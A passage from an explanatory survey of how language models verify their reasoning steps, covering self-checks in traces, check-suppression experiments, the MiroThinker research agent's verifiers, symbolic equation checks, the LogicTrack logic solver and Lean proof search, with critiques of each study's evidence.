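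Most mistakes also did not contribute to a wrong answer. Across the three reasoning models in mathematics and science, an average of 79.6% of wrong steps never fed into a final answer, 6.0% fed into a right one and 14.4% into a wrong one. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues inspected 30 of the unused mistakes. The model had abandoned 12 of them when it tried another strategy and had corrected 10. Three depended on an assumption that the model later rejected, two were irrelevant facts, and the annotation had missed a link for the other three.

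These results are evidence against the claim that local self-checking always fails. They don't contradict the earlier self-correction experiments, many of which asked older models to revise finished answers. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also cite other studies for the claim that checks of a final answer mostly restate it, whether or not it is right, but did not measure this themselves.

### Whether the checks cause the success

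Observation can't show that the checks caused the correct answers. A correction comes later in the trace than the step it replaces, when the model may already have found a good approach. The correction would then be more likely to contribute to the final answer even if checking had no effect.

The links between steps are uncertain too. The best language model's links matched those of human annotators with an $F_1$ of only 0.65, although the score was 0.87 when a person corrected the model's annotations instead of starting from scratch. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the links with a test from *Thought Anchors* that blocks a model's attention to one step and measures how its predictions for a later step change. The test did not predict the written links significantly better than choosing the nearest steps did. The steps a trace appears to use may therefore differ from those that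 influenced the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that when a prompt hinted at the answer, a model mostly wrote traces in which no single step had much lasting effect.

The amount of checking a model does is a poor guide to how useful that checking is. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) labelled 410,991 sentences written by 15 models. On olympiad-level problems, verification made up 9% to 12% of the text from open reasoning models and 3% to 5% of the text from standard models. But it made up 56% of the text from Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode on grade-school problems, where the model presumably needed checks least.

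Across 500 of these traces, moving from a proposed answer to a check was associated with being correct, while moving straight from tentative exploration to a check was associated with being wrong. A model may explore and check more on problems that are hard for it, so the second pattern doesn't mean that checking made the results worse.

Removing the checks gives better evidence of their effect. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 label checks in traces by reasoning models and found that about 85% to 95% only confirmed the earlier result. They then ran three models on five sets of mathematics problems. Whenever a classifier detected the start of a check, they inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and that it should proceed.

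| Model | Normal accuracy | All detected checks suppressed | Some checks suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9 | 81.2 | 83.5 |

Suppressing every detected check lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons and shortened the traces by 11% to 13%. The few checks that found a mistake therefore helped accuracy. Part of the loss may come from the reassuring sentence that was inserted, which was false whenever there was a mistake to find.

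In the selective version, the method looked up 30 similar checks from past traces before each new check and suppressed the new check only if more than 80% of the similar ones had been unnecessary. This shortened the text by 8% to 9% with little change in accuracy. About 30% of the past checks in this collection had found or corrected an error, a much larger share than in the first analysis, so the share of useful checks seems to depend heavily on the problems and the labelling.

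Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cutting off Qwen3-8B's reasoning after its first proposed answer lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Text after the first answer can evidently affect accuracy, even if most final checks restate the answer. But the cut removed new approaches as well as checks.

### Doubting a step without deleting it

A step-level beam search can permanently prune a good prefix because of a low score. When a model wrongly flags a step in its own trace, the step stays in its context, so the model can redo the calculation, confirm the step and continue from it.

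A reasoning model's doubt about a step is only a weak sign that the step is wrong. In ReasoningFlow's mathematics and science traces, 78.1% of the steps that models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those they were unsure about and 45.6% of those they criticised. If a search had deleted every criticised step, almost half of the deleted steps would have been correct. The exact figures depend on the annotator, but the order stayed the same when GPT-5.1 replaced the Gemini models as annotator on a subset of traces.

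Conventional PRMs work poorly on such traces. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found that 24% to 51% of the steps that existing PRMs marked as wrong were plans or reflections, which make no claim that could be wrong.

If a model tries again whenever a check rejects its step, even a poor check can help, as long as it is more likely to accept a correct step than a wrong one. Suppose a model writes a correct step 90% of the time, and the check accepts 70% of correct steps and 40% of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the check accepts a step, Iyengar's formula for accepted solutions implies that the accepted step is correct 94% of the time. Over 20 steps, the chance of making no mistakes rises from 12% to 29%. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves for a simplified task that reflection can improve accuracy without a strong verifier if the verifier's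 error rates are low enough.

The calculation assumes that both the attempts and the check's errors are independent. In a real trace, the rejected step stays in the context and may lead the model to repeat it. A check by the same model may also miss the same mistake every time.

### A research agent with two verifiers

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), from the company MiroMind, describes a system that judges both single steps and complete traces. MiroThinker-1.7 answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. MiroThinker-H1 adds a local verifier and a global verifier. The local verifier prompts the agent to consider alternatives and gather feedback before it acts on its first choice. The global verifier reviews all the evidence collected, and if the evidence is insufficient, the agent must extend its reasoning or try again. The system then returns the answer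 with the most complete and reliable supporting evidence.

MiroMind tested the local verifier alone on 295 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. It chose questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often failed. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, and the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211.

This is strong evidence that step-level checks can help an agent, but the choice of questions may exaggerate the gain. If the same runs were used to choose the questions and to set the baseline score, some of the failures were bad luck, and a second try would have done better even without a verifier. The number of steps probably fell because the agent restarted less often. On BrowseComp, an agent that reaches 300 turns without an answer discards its work and starts again, so 1,185 steps is nearly four full attempts.

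The report has no similar test of the global verifier. It credits this verifier with gains of 14.2 points on the full BrowseComp benchmark and 4.8 to 8.3 points on three others. But these gains are the differences between MiroThinker-1.7 and the complete H1 system, which also has the local verifier and uses more computation.

H1's headline BrowseComp score of 88.2% also required an unusually large amount of compute. At 16 times the compute, which MiroMind calls the default, H1 scored 85.9%, the same as the reported score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reaching 88.2% took four times that much. The report doesn't compare H1 with a vote over many runs of MiroThinker-1.7, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires verification.

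### Checking equations during generation

External checks can catch errors that more self-questioning would miss. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which models drafted an answer, wrote questions about its claims, answered them separately and revised the draft. For the formation energies of materials, this lowered the error rate only from 31.3% to 29.5%. Correction with tools worked much better, because the tools could supply reference values that the models lacked.

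Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, apply a cheap external check to equations.

1. A program watches the text as the model writes it and extracts each completed equation.
2. Algebra software substitutes sample numbers for the variables and compares the two sides.
3. If the two sides disagree, the program removes whatever the model wrote after that step.
4. It adds a comment that the line is wrong, usually with the two conflicting values, and the model continues.

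The wrong equation stays in the trace so the model can see what to fix. The program intervenes at most three times per problem and ignores equations it can't evaluate. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the model keeps writing.

The researchers tested three models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five runs per problem.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers with an intervention |
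| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 21.8% |

The checks increased the number of tokens by 6% to 7%, far less than a second complete trace would. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers that triggered the check and barely changed among the others, which suggests that the interventions caused the gain.

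Without interventions, about half of the Qwen3-30B traces that the check would have flagged still reached the right answer. The check would have flagged over half of all traces, but those that were both flagged and wrong made up at most 27% of the total (72% of the 37.6% that were wrong). Some of the flagged traces reached the right answer presumably because the model corrected its own mistake. In others, the equation may have been true under the problem's assumptions, which the program ignores. Deleting every flagged trace would have discarded many correct answers, whereas a comment gave the model a chance to respond.

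The check can't detect whether the model has misread the problem or chosen a hopeless method, so a correct calculation from a false premise passes. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) lists the opposite failure for rule-based and mathematical checks, which can mark a valid alternative route as wrong.

### Logic solvers

Logic solvers can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, built a system that runs this test after every step. The model states the facts it is using, any background assumptions, such as "a father is a parent", and its conclusion. A language model translates these into formal logic. The solver then checks whether the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows.

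A second score measures whether the premises come from the problem and are consistent, and whether the assumptions are reasonable. If the combined score is too low, the system gives the model an explanation of the failure and prompts it to rewrite the step.

LogicTrack reduced the share of unverified steps much more consistently than it improved accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested it with seven models on eight benchmarks. The share of steps that the solver could not verify fell in 52 of the 56 comparisons, while accuracy rose in 29, stayed the same in nine and fell in 18. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of unverified steps fell from 42% to 19%, but average accuracy stayed at just under 58%. On one set of science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 75.3%.

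Where accuracy improved, the solver's verdict on the conclusion didn't account for the whole gain. On a set of tax-law questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 73.2% with the full system and to 71.0% when the system judged only the premises. The comparison lacks a control that rejects steps at random, so feedback and extra attempts may explain part of the improvement.

Not every part of LogicTrack is exact, either. The solver's reasoning is reliable, but it applies to a translation that might not preserve the meaning of the model's original text. A language model also helps judge whether the background assumptions are acceptable.

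Hu and colleagues then trained smaller models on traces that contained a rejected step, a marker for backtracking and the verified replacement. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy rose to 68.1% without a solver, but the share of its reasoning that the solver could verify improved less than when the solver was in use. The training data came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so some of the accuracy gain may come from practice on similar questions.

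### Competition mathematics and formal proof

The main systems for mathematics and logic judge at different levels.

| System | What it checks | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BiVerify | The final answer and main claims, often with programs | After a complete solution |
| MATH-VF | Individual statements, with a formal translation and tools | After a complete solution |
| LogicReward and VeriCoT | Each step, with a logic solver | After a complete response, to select training data |
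| LogicTrack | Each step, with a logic solver | During generation |
| Elimelech and colleagues' method | Equations, by substituting numbers | During generation |
| Proof search in Lean | Each formal command and the finished proof | During and after generation |

Like BiVerify, MATH-VF can use everything after a doubtful claim, and it sends a faulty solution back for revision instead of pruning it partway through.

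Provers such as AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover use formal verification to train models and to guide proof writing, as Elimelech and colleagues note. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes a proof as a series of commands. Lean rejects any command that breaks the rules and shows what remains to be proved after each valid one. It accepts a finished proof only if every inference is valid.

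Checking finished proofs exactly prevents false approvals, which otherwise limit the gains from repeated sampling, so the success rate equals coverage. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs in meaning from the original problem.

Exact checks of single steps offer a weaker guarantee, because a valid step can lead to a goal that can't be proved. Suppose the goal is to prove "P or Q", where P is false and Q is true. A model may try to prove P, since that would be enough. Lean accepts the step and replaces the goal with P, which can't be proved, so the search has to go back and choose Q.

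A proof search therefore still has to estimate which valid steps are promising. A bad estimate can waste time, but it can't lead to a false proof because the final check is exact.

### What developers' reports leave out

Reports on complete systems often omit the details needed to tell which check improved the results. MiroMind gives H1's budget as multiples of an unspecified unit, without token counts or prices. It doesn't report how often either verifier rejected good work, or how many attempts the global verifier compared before choosing an answer. A low false-rejection rate might explain why local checks helped, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

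Elimelech and colleagues give more detail, reporting token counts, processor time and the amount of discarded text. But they compare their method only with unchecked generation, and LogicTrack's main comparison is with an ordinary chain of thought. Neither comparison shows whether checking steps beats a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

Much of the evidence also excludes the strongest commercial models, because their developers hide the reasoning. Li, Fan and colleagues could label only the final responses of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which contained little exploration or checking. The hidden traces may contain much more of both, as well as failed attempts, but outside researchers can't count any of these.
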